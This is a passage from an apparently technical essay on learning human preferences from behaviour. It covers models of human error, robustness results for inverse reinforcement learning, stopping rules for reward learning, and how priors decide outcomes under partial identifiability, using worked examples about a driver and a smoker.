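The degenerate goals score about zero because they are either as complex as the behaviour or satisfied by any behaviour. The opposite goal scores below zero because Ines is so bad at pursuing it that almost any simple policy does better. Accounting for competence therefore separates goals that tie on simplicity alone.

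It is less clear whether the measure picks out a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent is optimal for two utility functions, the two must agree locally, up to scale and an added constant. In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, the forum user Frank_R asked whether one could alter a utility function in places the optimal policy never visits. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated. One can set the utility to zero after some action the agent never takes, and the agent's behaviour remains optimal.

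Kosoy suggested four repairs. The utility function could depend only on what the agent observes and not on its actions, or it could belong to a class called instrumental reward functions. One could also compare the two functions only along the path the agent follows, though this may not be enough for a machine that is supposed to do better than the agent. Or one could require the agent to act optimally even after actions it would never take, but it is unclear how to extend this to imperfect agents.

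Kosoy notes that one can presumably infer an agent's utility function more or less exactly only as the agent approaches perfection, when nobody can improve on what it does. For a less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. To avoid this, Kosoy proposes giving the machine an advantage over the person, such as faster computing, but the proposal is still informal.

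Small differences in complexity can determine whether Ines's cake counts as something she wants or as a mistake. Suppose that adding "and cake, whenever it is in sight" to her goal raises its complexity from 100 to 115. She pursues this amended goal more successfully, so the complexity of the simplest policy that matches her success might rise from 700 to 720. The score would then rise from 600 to 605, and cake would count as something she wants. If the policy's complexity rose only to 710, the score would fall to 595 and the cake would count as a mistake. The formula gives equal weight to the simplicity of the goal and Ines's competence at pursuing it, but nothing in her behaviour shows that this weighting is right.

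## Choosing a model of human error, and the cost of a wrong one

No one can tell from behaviour which of Ines's choices are mistakes, so anyone who builds a value learner has to settle this another way. Each of the five main options depends on its own normative assumption. The last column of the table is a judgement about whose agreement that assumption needs.

| Way of modelling error | What it assumes about wants and mistakes | Who would have to accept it |
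|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | What someone does most often is best by their own standards | The person, for every habit the learner observes |
| Named biases | The listed deviations are errors, and the rest of the behaviour reflects wants | The person, and whoever drew up the list |
| A planner learned from data | People err in the same way in similar tasks, and are either close to optimal or have known goals in some tasks | The people observed, and whoever states the known goals |
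| People's own judgements | A considered verdict on a choice outranks the choice | The person, when choosing as well as afterwards |
| Knowledge of the brain | One particular process in the brain carries what the person wants | Neuroscientists for the facts, the person for the weight they get |

Noisy rationality, usually in the Boltzmann form, is the default model of human error. It has only one parameter, $\beta$, but it treats every mistake as random, and people also make systematic errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, therefore built specific biases, such as favoring immediate rewards, into the learner's model of people.

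Picking the right bias is difficult. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that models only impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

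Knowing which bias a person has doesn't fully determine how to model them. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of people who discount hyperbolically. In their gym example, a *resolute* person buys the membership and exercises as planned. A *naive* person buys it but then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* person foresees going home and doesn't buy it. All three have the same reward function and discounting, so a learner has to assume one of these types before it can infer anything from an unused membership.

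Researchers could ask people which of their choices were mistakes, but the answers may be biased too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that experimenters who misjudge those biases would stay wrong about what their subjects want. Brain research could show how a choice came about, as with the poker player Alice. Even if it found that craving and enjoyment depend on different circuits, someone would still have to decide whether a craving counts as something the person wants.

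### A smoker who wants to quit

Marek smokes after lunch on most days and wants to quit. Suppose each cigarette gives him 4 points of pleasure immediately and takes away 6 points of health one step later, so he loses 2 points overall. He discounts hyperbolically, with weights of $1/(1+t)$ as before. At lunch, the cigarette is worth $4 - 6/2 = 1$ to him. In the morning, three steps earlier, it is worth $4/4 - 6/5 = -0.2$, so he plans not to smoke. With Boltzmann noise and $\beta = 1$, he smokes on 73 percent of days.

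A learner assumes that Marek is Boltzmann-rational and discounts exponentially, with $\gamma = 0.9$. For simplicity, suppose it already knows how much pleasure he gets and considers only two values for the harm.

| Candidate | Value of a cigarette in the learner's model | Predicted share of smoking days |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 6: better off quitting | $4 - 0.9 \times 6 = -1.4$ | 20% |
| Harm of 2: better off smoking | $4 - 0.9 \times 2 = 2.2$ | 90% |

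Neither prediction is right, but 90 percent is closer to the truth. Each day on which Marek smokes multiplies the odds in favor of the second candidate by about 4.6, and each day on which he doesn't divides them by about 8. If the odds start even and he smokes on seven of the first ten days, they reach 78 to 1. After thirty days, with smoking on 22 of them, the odds are about 17 million to 1 that he is better off smoking.

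The learner becomes more confident because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other. If $q(x)$ is the true frequency of each choice $x$, the logarithm of the odds between candidates $R_B$ and $R_A$ grows per observation by an average of

$$\sum_x q(x)\, \log \frac{P(x \mid R_B)}{P(x \mid R_A)}$$

This is about 0.55 for Marek. Unless the average is zero, the odds grow exponentially in favour of whichever candidate fits better, even if both fit badly. A high posterior therefore shows that one candidate beats the others under the assumed model of error, but it is not evidence for that model. With the right model, the predictions would be 73 percent for a harm of 6 and 95 percent for a harm of 2, and the same thirty days would favour the first by about 3,000 to 1.

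Checking the learner's predictions might not reveal the problem. If the learner could choose any value for the harm, it would settle on 3.33 and predict 73 percent exactly. It would still be wrong about whether to buy Marek cigarettes, even though it correctly predicted how often he smokes.

Other behaviour might expose the error. If Marek regularly accepts a small inconvenience in the morning to leave his cigarettes at home, exponential discounting can't explain it, because a cigarette worth having at lunch would also seem worth having from the morning. But this shows only that he values the cigarette differently at different times. Someone still has to decide that the morning valuation is the one to serve and the lunchtime one is a mistake.

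### Which wrong models do no harm

Every model of a person is wrong somewhere, so it matters which errors a learner can survive. Skalse and Abate write $f$ for the model the learner assumes and $g$ for the way the person really behaves. The learner observes $g(R^*)$ and settles on some reward function $R_H$ that would produce this behaviour under its own model:

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The assumed model of human behaviour, $f$, is *robust* to the real one, $g$, if every reward function $R_H$ that the learner might infer is equivalent to the true reward function $R^*$ in the respect that matters, for instance by having the same optimal policies. The definition adds two technical requirements, that $f$ can account for any behaviour $g$ might produce, and that the learner would infer a reward function equivalent to $R^*$ if $f$ were correct.

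For the Boltzmann model, they prove exactly when the learner ends up with the right optimal policies. The person must take every action sometimes, and in every state $s$ the most frequent actions must be the best ones:

$$\arg\max_a\, \pi(a \mid s) = \arg\max_a\, Q^*(s,a)$$

The other mistakes can follow any pattern. The condition makes sense because a Boltzmann learner always ranks more frequent actions as more valuable. The condition fails for Marek, who usually makes the worse choice at lunch. If the same weakness led him to smoke on only 40 percent of days, the learner would misjudge how much he minds the harm but would still advise him correctly.

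Getting the full ranking of policies right is much harder. For that purpose, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of $\beta$. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ can learn which option is better from the earlier labeller, who presses the wrong button one time in ten, but it infers a gap of 2.2 points for every pair. It therefore can't tell a policy that makes trivial mistakes from one that makes serious mistakes.

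A learner that assumes people behave optimally cannot treat any choice as a mistake. If Ines once takes the motorway by mistake, the learner has to conclude that the motorway is as good as the river road.

A model that is nearly right about behaviour can still be badly wrong about rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that small errors about behaviour guarantee small errors about rewards only if very different reward functions always lead to clearly different behaviour, and that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward meets this condition. Their proof uses reward functions close to zero. Suppose Ines prefers one road by 0.04 points and takes it on 51 percent of evenings. If her preference were reversed, she would take it on 49 percent. An error of two percentage points in the model is then enough to make us infer the opposite preference.

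This result sounds worse than it is, because Skalse and Abate's distance measure ignores the scale of the rewards and so counts two opposite preferences as maximally far apart however little depends on them. They note that such faint preferences are improbable and could be excluded. But a preference is faint here if it is small relative to the noise in a person's choices. Someone who cares a great deal about a question but barely understands it may also choose almost at random, and a small error in the model could then do real harm.

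The results on discounting and on the effects of actions are worse. If the learner is wrong about the discount factor $\gamma$ or the transition probabilities $\tau$, even by an arbitrarily small amount, none of the standard models can guarantee that the learned reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance.

On Ines's longer trip, the true rewards are 1 for driving straight home, 0 for the drive out and 2 for the bank. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 could infer rewards of 1, 17.8 and −20, because $17.8 - 0.8 \times 20 - 1 = 0.8$ is exactly the gap between the two routes that her choices reveal. The damage comes if somebody then corrects the discount factor to 0.9 but keeps the inferred rewards. The river route is then worth $17.8 - 18 = -0.2$, less than the 1 for driving straight home, so the machine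 sends her straight home.

The error is large only because the rewards were already ambiguous. If the learner knew the first two rewards, its wrong discount factor would only change its estimate for the bank from 2 to 2.25. The error is harmless while the machine keeps planning with the same wrong factor on the same roads, because its best route is still the one Ines takes most often. It can do harm once someone corrects the factor or the roads change. A smaller mistake about $\gamma$ reverses the advice only if the rewards are more extreme, so limiting how much any outcome can matter helps here too.

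### The cost in simulated people

These theorems describe worst cases, and Chan and colleagues measured what happens on average. They simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, which they needed to check the learner's answers. They modeled eight kinds of irrationality, each by changing one part of a perfect planner's calculation. For example, an optimist overrates the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person looks only a few steps ahead. The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments, and the learner had to find the true reward function among 64 candidates.

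The score was the *log loss*, $-\log P(R^* \mid D)$, which is lower the more probability the learner gives to the true reward function. A learner that ignores the data and keeps a uniform prior scores $\log 64 \approx 4.16$. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could have a higher loss than this, meaning that even after seeing data, it gave the true reward function a probability below 1/64 on a geometric average. The increase in loss from assuming the wrong model was also much larger than the differences in loss between kinds of irrationality.

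In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. The Boltzmann learner infers that the two rewards are about equally good.

Their other results are more encouraging. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of human bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another did better.

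Like random errors, systematic errors can be informative when the learner's model of them is right. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, guessing gives a log loss of $\log 4 \approx 1.386$. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way under all four, so the learner learned almost nothing and its loss was 1.383. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the reward function gave speed enough weight, and merged otherwise. The loss fell to 0.690, equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of 50 percent instead of 25. The learner knew exactly how far ahead each driver planned.

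How reassuring this is depends on how well the list of biases describes real people. Chan and colleagues tested one bias at a time, but they note that people have a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has discovered yet.

### Learning the errors from data

If the list of biases will always be incomplete, a learner could try to infer the planner itself. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They used six types of agent, each in a precise and a noisy version: one optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident, one underconfident and two that discounted hyperbolically. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations and used a neural network that can imitate a planning procedure.

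Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the problem is unsolvable if the planner can be any function, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. Every version of their method assumed that an agent plans the same way on every grid. One version also received the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the rewards in the remaining 1,000. Another received no rewards but started from a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

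The table shows the reward a machine collected when it planned using what the learner had inferred. Each figure is a share of the maximum reward, averaged over all the agents.

| What the learner did | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
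| Learned the planner with neither aid | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both standard assumptions, but only when the network was given some help. In the last row, nothing constrained how the network explained the behaviour, and the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Yet this version was better at predicting what agents would do when the walls moved. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72 percent of actions correctly, against 64 percent for the version that started close to optimal. A developer who chose between these two methods by predictive accuracy would therefore pick the one that is worse at inferring rewards.

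Using the network also reduced the reward recovered. For the optimal agent, an exact planning procedure recovered 98.1 percent of the possible reward, while the network version with some known rewards recovered 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases, and recommend a middle way between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. They expected better networks to narrow the gap. Better engineering wouldn't fix the result in the last row of the table, because the method there lacked an assumption about what the agents were trying to do.

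Which kind of error is worse to ignore depends on the task. Although the same exact procedure was built for an optimal agent, it recovered 96 to 99 percent from four of the five biased agents in their precise versions, presumably because these agents still ended up on the best square. It recovered only 8.7 percent from the noisy version of the optimal agent. On these grids, ignoring random slips could therefore do far more harm than ignoring a regular bias. At Marek's lunch, ignoring the regular bias is worse because that bias changes which option he usually takes.

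### People who are still finding out what they like

All the models so far describe someone whose way of choosing stays fixed. But people often try things to find out whether they like them, and their early choices are then weak evidence of what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees such a person's actions but not the reward the person experiences from each one.

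Their weakest assumption is that the person's average regret vanishes. If $a^*$ is the best action and $a_t$ is the one taken at time $t$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t)\big) \le f(T), \qquad \frac{f(T)}{T} \to 0$$

Someone who samples several genres of film may end up watching mostly thrillers. An observer can make good recommendations by suggesting whatever genre the viewer watched last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most $1 + f(T)$ in total, barely more than the viewer loses while exploring. With several states, the observer repeats the viewer's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus $f(T)$.

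The observer learns little else. Suppose the viewer watches only thrillers from the first evening. All genres may be equally good, or thrillers may be worth 1 and everything else 0. The viewer has no regret in either case, and no estimate can be close to both reward functions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the total error in the estimated rewards can grow in proportion to $T$, whatever method the observer uses. The observer can keep suggesting thrillers but won't know what to suggest when they run out.

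The observer can do better under the stronger assumption that the viewer chooses with Boltzmann noise of known $\beta$, based on estimates of the rewards that improve over time. The observer can then count how often the viewer picks each genre and convert the frequencies into rewards, up to an added constant. If the viewer's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the average error shrinks towards zero. The bound is weak for genres that the viewer rarely picks. As in the earlier results on noise, the observer learns about the viewer's second and third choices from the viewer's continuing mistakes.

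Vanishing regret is also a normative assumption, since it means that people eventually do what is best for them. It fails for Marek, who loses an average of about 1.5 points per day for as long as he keeps smoking. An observer who assumed it of him would again conclude that he prefers to smoke. In the model, each person also has a fixed reward function to discover, so it does not cover someone whose tastes form or change through the films they watch.

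### Whether cognitive science can supply the model

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. He argues that we would still not know how to extract even a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. A better predictive model doesn't solve this, because even a perfect one reproduces the person's mistakes without marking them as mistakes.

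Christiano attributes to Russell the more hopeful view that cognitive science may keep pace with AI, so that machines would have a better account of human error by the time they were capable enough to need one. Chan and colleagues' results give this view some support. A learner that knew roughly what kind of error to expect often did far better than one that assumed random noise, so the science could be useful before it was complete.

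The model would have to be accurate in the right places, though. Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will be entirely free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains, and they show how much damage a small error can do once circumstances change. A more capable machine is also likely to change people's circumstances more, so it needs a more accurate model.

Russell's hope is most plausible where people already agree on what counts as a mistake. Nobody wants to misjudge how long a paper will take, so once psychologists have measured how much people underestimate the time, a machine can correct for it. But even if research established exactly how Marek's valuation of a cigarette changes between morning and lunch, and Christiano and Russell both accepted every finding, someone would still have to decide which valuation the machine should act on. Marek is the most obvious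 person to decide, but he may give one answer at breakfast and another after lunch.

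## Deciding when to stop learning

Even if Marek and all his advisers agree on which of his choices are mistakes, a machine that learns from those choices still needs a *stopping rule*, a condition for deciding when it has learned enough to stop learning and act. The rules in the table use different definitions of "finished".

| The learner stops when | Sense of "finished" | How the rule can mislead |
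|---|---|---|
| Its policy has stopped changing | 4: no further evidence would change what it does | The latest evidence may only have repeated the earlier evidence |
| It correctly predicts choices it did not train on | 2: one equivalence class remains | Every reward function in the class predicts equally well |
| Its posterior is narrow enough | 1: one reward function remains | This may never happen, or the prior alone may bring it about |
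| Its regret is below a threshold, with stated confidence | 3: the policy is good enough for the task | The confidence depends on the prior and the model of error |
| The next answer would cost more than it is worth | 4, with the cost of evidence included | The learner may still be quite likely to be wrong |

Checking whether a policy has stopped changing is easy, but a learner can pass this check just because its data are repetitive. If Ines takes the river road on three dry Mondays, a navigation app using this check would give the same advice each time and stop learning before it had any data on her driving in the rain.

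A learner is less likely to succeed by luck when it predicts held-out choices, which it did not train on. But correct predictions don't show whether Ines likes the river or dislikes motorways. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the network that made better predictions inferred far worse rewards.

A learner could also wait until few reward functions remain probable. *Beyond Labels* (2026) studies a learner that asks people to rank or select items and stops once its posterior is concentrated enough. The expected number of questions is finite, because each question adds a steady amount of information on average. If two reward functions predict the same answers to every question, no answer can distinguish them, and the posterior can't narrow any further.

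### A robot that judges its own training

Trinh and colleagues based their rule on regret. Their robot stops asking for demonstrations once its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\alpha$. The robot cannot calculate its regret, because it doesn't know the true reward function $R^*$. But it can calculate what its regret would be under each reward function it considers possible. After every demonstration, it goes through these steps:

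1. It updates its posterior with the Boltzmann model of error and a uniform prior. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as types of terrain.
2. It draws many reward functions from the posterior with a random walk that visits the more probable ones more often.
3. It works out the best policy for the most probable reward function. This is the policy it would use if it stopped now.
4. For each reward function it has drawn, it calculates how much this policy would lose if that function were the true one.
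5. It sorts the losses and finds the level that a share $\alpha$ of them do not exceed. If this level is at most $\varepsilon$, it stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

The level in the last step is called the *value at risk*, a term from finance. If it is 0.1 for $\alpha = 0.95$, the robot is 95 percent confident that its regret is at most 0.1.

A threshold in raw reward units would mean little, since rewards have no natural unit. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide the loss by what someone would lose by acting at random:

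$$\frac{V_R^* - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^* - V_R^{\text{rand}}}$$

A score of 0 means the policy is the best one, and 1 means it is no better than random. If Ines dislikes motorways, the motorway is worth −35, the river road −30 and the town road −25, and a road picked at random is worth −30 on average. An app that always sends her along the river road then scores $(-25 + 30)/(-25 + 30) = 1$.

The robot also has to allow for bad luck in its sampling. If it draws 100 reward functions, the 95th smallest loss looks like a natural estimate of the 95 percent level, but it is too low about 62 percent of the time. The chance that the $j$-th smallest of $n$ losses $Z_j$ lies above the true level $\nu_\alpha$ is

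$$P(\nu_\alpha < Z_j) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{n}{i}\, \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

For the 99th smallest loss, this chance is 96 percent, so a robot that needs 95 percent confidence in its bound should use that one. The correction accounts for errors in sampling from the posterior, but not for errors in the posterior itself.

### How well the robot judged

Trinh and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated environments. Two of them, a grid with different kinds of terrain and a road with traffic, had a finite number of states. The other two, a spacecraft landing on the moon and a robot moving around a pit of lava, had continuous states. The simulated demonstrators started from random states and always acted optimally.

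They compared it with two simpler rules. Under one, the robot stopped when its policy had not changed for a set number of demonstrations. Under the other, it set aside every few demonstrations and stopped when its policy matched all those set aside. A good rule stops the robot once its true regret is below the threshold, and not before. They measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect record and falls with premature stops and needless delays.

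In the two finite environments, the regret rule scored close to 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The no-change rule needed slightly fewer than the regret rule, but it scored much lower because a policy can stop changing while it is still bad. In the continuous environments, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative, and its F1 scores did not differ significantly from those of the held-out rule.

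Older guarantees require far more demonstrations. To bring normalised regret below 0.1 with 95 percent confidence on a set of grids, a bound from Abbeel and Ng's work requires 1,624,056 demonstrations, and one from Syed and Schapire's requires 3,654,126. For a threshold of 0.5, they still require 64,963 and 146,166. In a separate test on a grid of 25 squares, Trinh and colleagues' bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

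Part of the saving comes from stronger assumptions. The older bounds limit how far the states visited in the demonstrations can differ from those the demonstrator visits in the long run. They hold for any weights the demonstrator gives to the features, and they need neither a prior nor a model of the demonstrator's mistakes. Trinh and colleagues' robot uses both and calculates its confidence by averaging over the reward functions it considers probable, so it can stop sooner if its prior and its model of error are about right.

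The stopping rule's accuracy stayed above 95 percent until around 30 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The rate of premature stops, the more dangerous error, stayed below 5 percent until around 20 percent were suboptimal. A systematic mistake that the model of error leaves out is more serious than these occasional bad demonstrations. For example, Marek's learner would have passed a 95 percent test within ten days while wrong about whether he should smoke.

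Eleven people then taught the robot through an online interface, without knowing which rule it was using. They received a reward function for the grid task and wrote their own for the driving task. The threshold was 0.3.

| | Regret rule | No-change rule | Held-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: user's rating out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
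| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: user's rating out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule clearly needed fewer demonstrations, but the differences in ratings could be due to chance. The robot needed over 60 percent fewer demonstrations from these users than from the simulated demonstrators, probably because people chose informative examples instead of random ones. The users also gave suboptimal demonstrations 14 percent of the time on the grid and 8 percent of the time in the driving task, where they were following reward functions they had written themselves.

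Trinh and colleagues also tried a rule for robots that already have a safe policy. Such a robot stops learning when it is confident that its new policy improves on the old one by a chosen percentage. Under either rule, letting the robot choose where the next demonstration would take place reduced the number it needed by about 13 percent.

When demonstrators gave ambiguous examples, such as repeats or moves that fit many goals, the robot kept asking for more. This is an advantage of the regret rule over the no-change rule, under which repetition is a reason to stop. But in these tests, another demonstration could always resolve the ambiguity. The robot learned a few weights on known features and used them in the same environment, so the permanent ambiguities described in earlier sections were unlikely to arise.

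A robot can also be too cautious. In the grid experiments of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations covered at most 25 states, and the posterior gave some probability to bad rewards in many of the others. The optimal policy did poorly under this posterior because it did not avoid the unfamiliar states, so a regret rule could reject it.

### Asking until the policy is good enough

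A robot that chooses its own questions can pick ones that help it meet the stopping condition. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this and proves that the method eventually stops. "PAC" stands for *probably approximately correct*, which here means that the robot's regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This is Trinh and colleagues' condition with $\delta = 1 - \alpha$.

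Learning a good policy can take less information than learning the reward function. Suppose a state has two actions, one known to be worth either 5 or 7 and the other worth 1. The first action is better either way, so a learner that only needs a good policy can stop asking about this state, while one that needs the reward function should keep asking.

A learner can also easily mistake a person's indifference for its own ignorance. An earlier method asked about the states where it was least able to predict the expert's next action. One of Bajgar and colleagues' test grids contains a jail that nobody can leave, where every action is equally useless and the expert acts at random. The earlier method asked about the jail every time and never learned anything useful. Bajgar and colleagues' method asks only where the answer could reveal something about the robot's regret.

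Their proof that the questions come to an end has three steps. If the robot has not yet met the condition, there must be a state where its chosen action has at least some minimum probability of being clearly worse than another. In that state, the expert would behave differently depending on whether the robot's action is good or bad, so watching the expert there gives at least some minimum amount of information. And the robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't gain that amount forever. For any prior, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

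$$\frac{4\log(3)\,|\mathcal{A}|^3\,(|\mathcal{A}|-1)^4\,|\mathcal{S}|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions.

The bound is far too loose to plan with. For a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In an experiment on a grid of that size, a version of the method met the condition with the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ by the 50th demonstration.

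The bound holds for any prior because the robot acts in the same environment where it watches the expert, and it knows $\beta$ and the effects of every action. The remaining ambiguity in the reward function is then harmless. In a new environment, that ambiguity may matter, and the second step of the proof can fail. Watching the expert might then give no information about which action is right, so the robot may never meet the condition.

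### When another question costs too much

Asking people questions takes up their time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, considered a robot that shows someone several trajectories and asks which is best. If $\omega$ stands for the weights in the person's reward function, $q$ for the answer and $c(Q)$ for the cost of question $Q$, the robot should stop exactly when

$$\max_Q\ \big[\, I(\omega;\, q \mid Q) - c(Q)\, \big] < 0$$

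$I$ is the information the answer is expected to give about $\omega$. Each answer tends to make the remaining questions less informative, so if no question is worth asking now, none is likely to be worth asking later. The robot therefore needs to look only one question ahead.

The information in an answer equals the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, minus the person's uncertainty when answering. A robot might ask whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. It can't predict the answer, but the person can hardly tell the two speeds apart, so the robot learns almost nothing about what they want. A popular earlier method ignored the person's uncertainty, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that a choice between two identical trajectories is an optimal question by that method's standard.

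Ines's app could ask her whether she likes the river or dislikes motorways. Suppose she answers correctly four times out of five. If the app assigns the two explanations equal probability, her answer provides an expected 0.28 bits of information. If it already assigns one of them a probability of 96 percent, the expected gain is only 0.05 bits. An app that asks only when the expected gain exceeds 0.1 bits would ask in the first case and stop in the second.

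The rule measures information in bits, which don't reflect how much is at stake. Her answer would be worth 0.28 bits whether the wrong road would lose her 5 points an evening or 5,000. Someone also has to decide how many bits justify taking a minute of her time.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* tested the rule on simulated users in four environments, and in all of them the rule achieved a nearly optimal total of information minus the penalty for asking questions. But the experimenters had set the penalty per question by finding where each simulated user's learning curve levelled off, which in effect applies the no-change rule. The test therefore shows that the rule handles a given penalty well, but not that the penalty was right.

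### When the prior gives the verdict

The drive home shows how partial identifiability affects a regret rule. Suppose the app assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to the candidate who likes the river, 0.2 to the one who dislikes motorways, and 0.3 to the one who counts only minutes. Years of evening drives on the river road rule out the third candidate. The other two keep their relative weights, so their probabilities become $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$ and $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$.

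They then stay there. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two reward functions as

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \cdot \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

If both predict the same data, the first fraction on the right is always 1, and the odds never move from the prior.

This does no harm until the town road opens. The river road then has a normalised regret of 0 with probability 0.71 and 1 with probability 0.29. For any threshold below 1, an app following a 95 percent rule will never stop learning, however many evenings it observes. With other priors, the same rule gives a different result on the same log.

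| Prior odds, likes the river to dislikes motorways | Posterior | Advice | 95 percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 20 | 0.71 and 0.29 | River road | Never stops |
| 96 to 4 | 0.96 and 0.04 | River road | Stops |
| 4 to 96 | 0.04 and 0.96 | Town road | Stops |

The app in the first row is the least worrying because it correctly reports uncertainty. Its developers might waste years collecting more of the same data, but they would know that something was missing. The other two apps both report 96 percent confidence but give opposite advice. Neither app's output shows that this confidence came from the prior.

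Statisticians have long known about this. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, showed that a Bayesian can always analyse a model whose parameters the data don't determine, as long as the prior is a proper probability distribution. But for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior, which Poirier called the absence of a "Bayesian free lunch".

More data does not solve partial identifiability. According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), even as data accumulates without limit, it only locates a region of possible values, and the prior determines the probabilities within that region. In most statistical problems, two people with different priors come to agree as the evidence grows, but here they may agree only on the region and never on the probabilities within it.

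Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, compared two ways of reporting uncertainty in large samples. A Bayesian 95 percent *credible set* contains 95 percent of the posterior probability. A frequentist 95 percent *confidence set* comes from a procedure that captures the true value at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that value is. Moon and Schorfheide found that the credible set leaves out some of the values that fit the data best, while the confidence set includes them all and extends slightly beyond them. In the second row of the table, the app's 95 percent credible set contains only the candidate who likes the river, although the other candidate explains every evening equally well.

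Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, add an important qualification. Data can change the probability of something they don't determine if the prior links it to something they do. Suppose that drivers can prefer the river road strongly or weakly, and for either of the two reasons:

| | Likes the river | Dislikes motorways |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 0.4 | 0.1 |
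| Weak preference | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At first, the two reasons are equally probable. If Ines's choices reveal a strong preference, the probability that she likes the river rises to 80 percent. The app has learned something about her reasons, but only because strong preferences usually come from liking the river under the prior. If surveys of other drivers support that link, this is a legitimate inference. The odds within the first row are still 4 to 1, as they were before the app had any data, and more evenings of data won't change them.

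A uniform prior, like the one Trinh and colleagues used, does not avoid the problem. Treating "likes the river" and "dislikes motorways" as equally likely gives each a probability of one half. But if someone divides the second into disliking noise, speed and lorries, a uniform prior over the four possibilities lowers the probability that Ines likes the river to one quarter, even though her behaviour has not changed.

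Simulations tend to hide this dependence on the prior. Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards in their random grids from the learner's own prior, so the prior was correct by construction. A policy that the learner considered 90 percent safe would be safe in about 90 percent of such grids. Nobody knows what distribution a real person's reward function was drawn from, or whether it makes sense to say it was drawn from one.

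### Testing without relying on one prior

A developer can check whether the verdict would change under a different prior. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* proposes this for economic models that the data only partly determine. The method considers a class of priors near a benchmark prior and looks for the decision with the best worst-case result over that class. Ines's developers could report that the app passes its 95 percent test for the river road only if the prior odds that she likes the river are at least 19 to 1. This is much more informative than reporting only that the app passed, because readers can judge whether those odds are reasonable.

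One can also do without a prior entirely and consider every reward function that fits the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculate the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee:

$$\mathcal{I} = \min_{x}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

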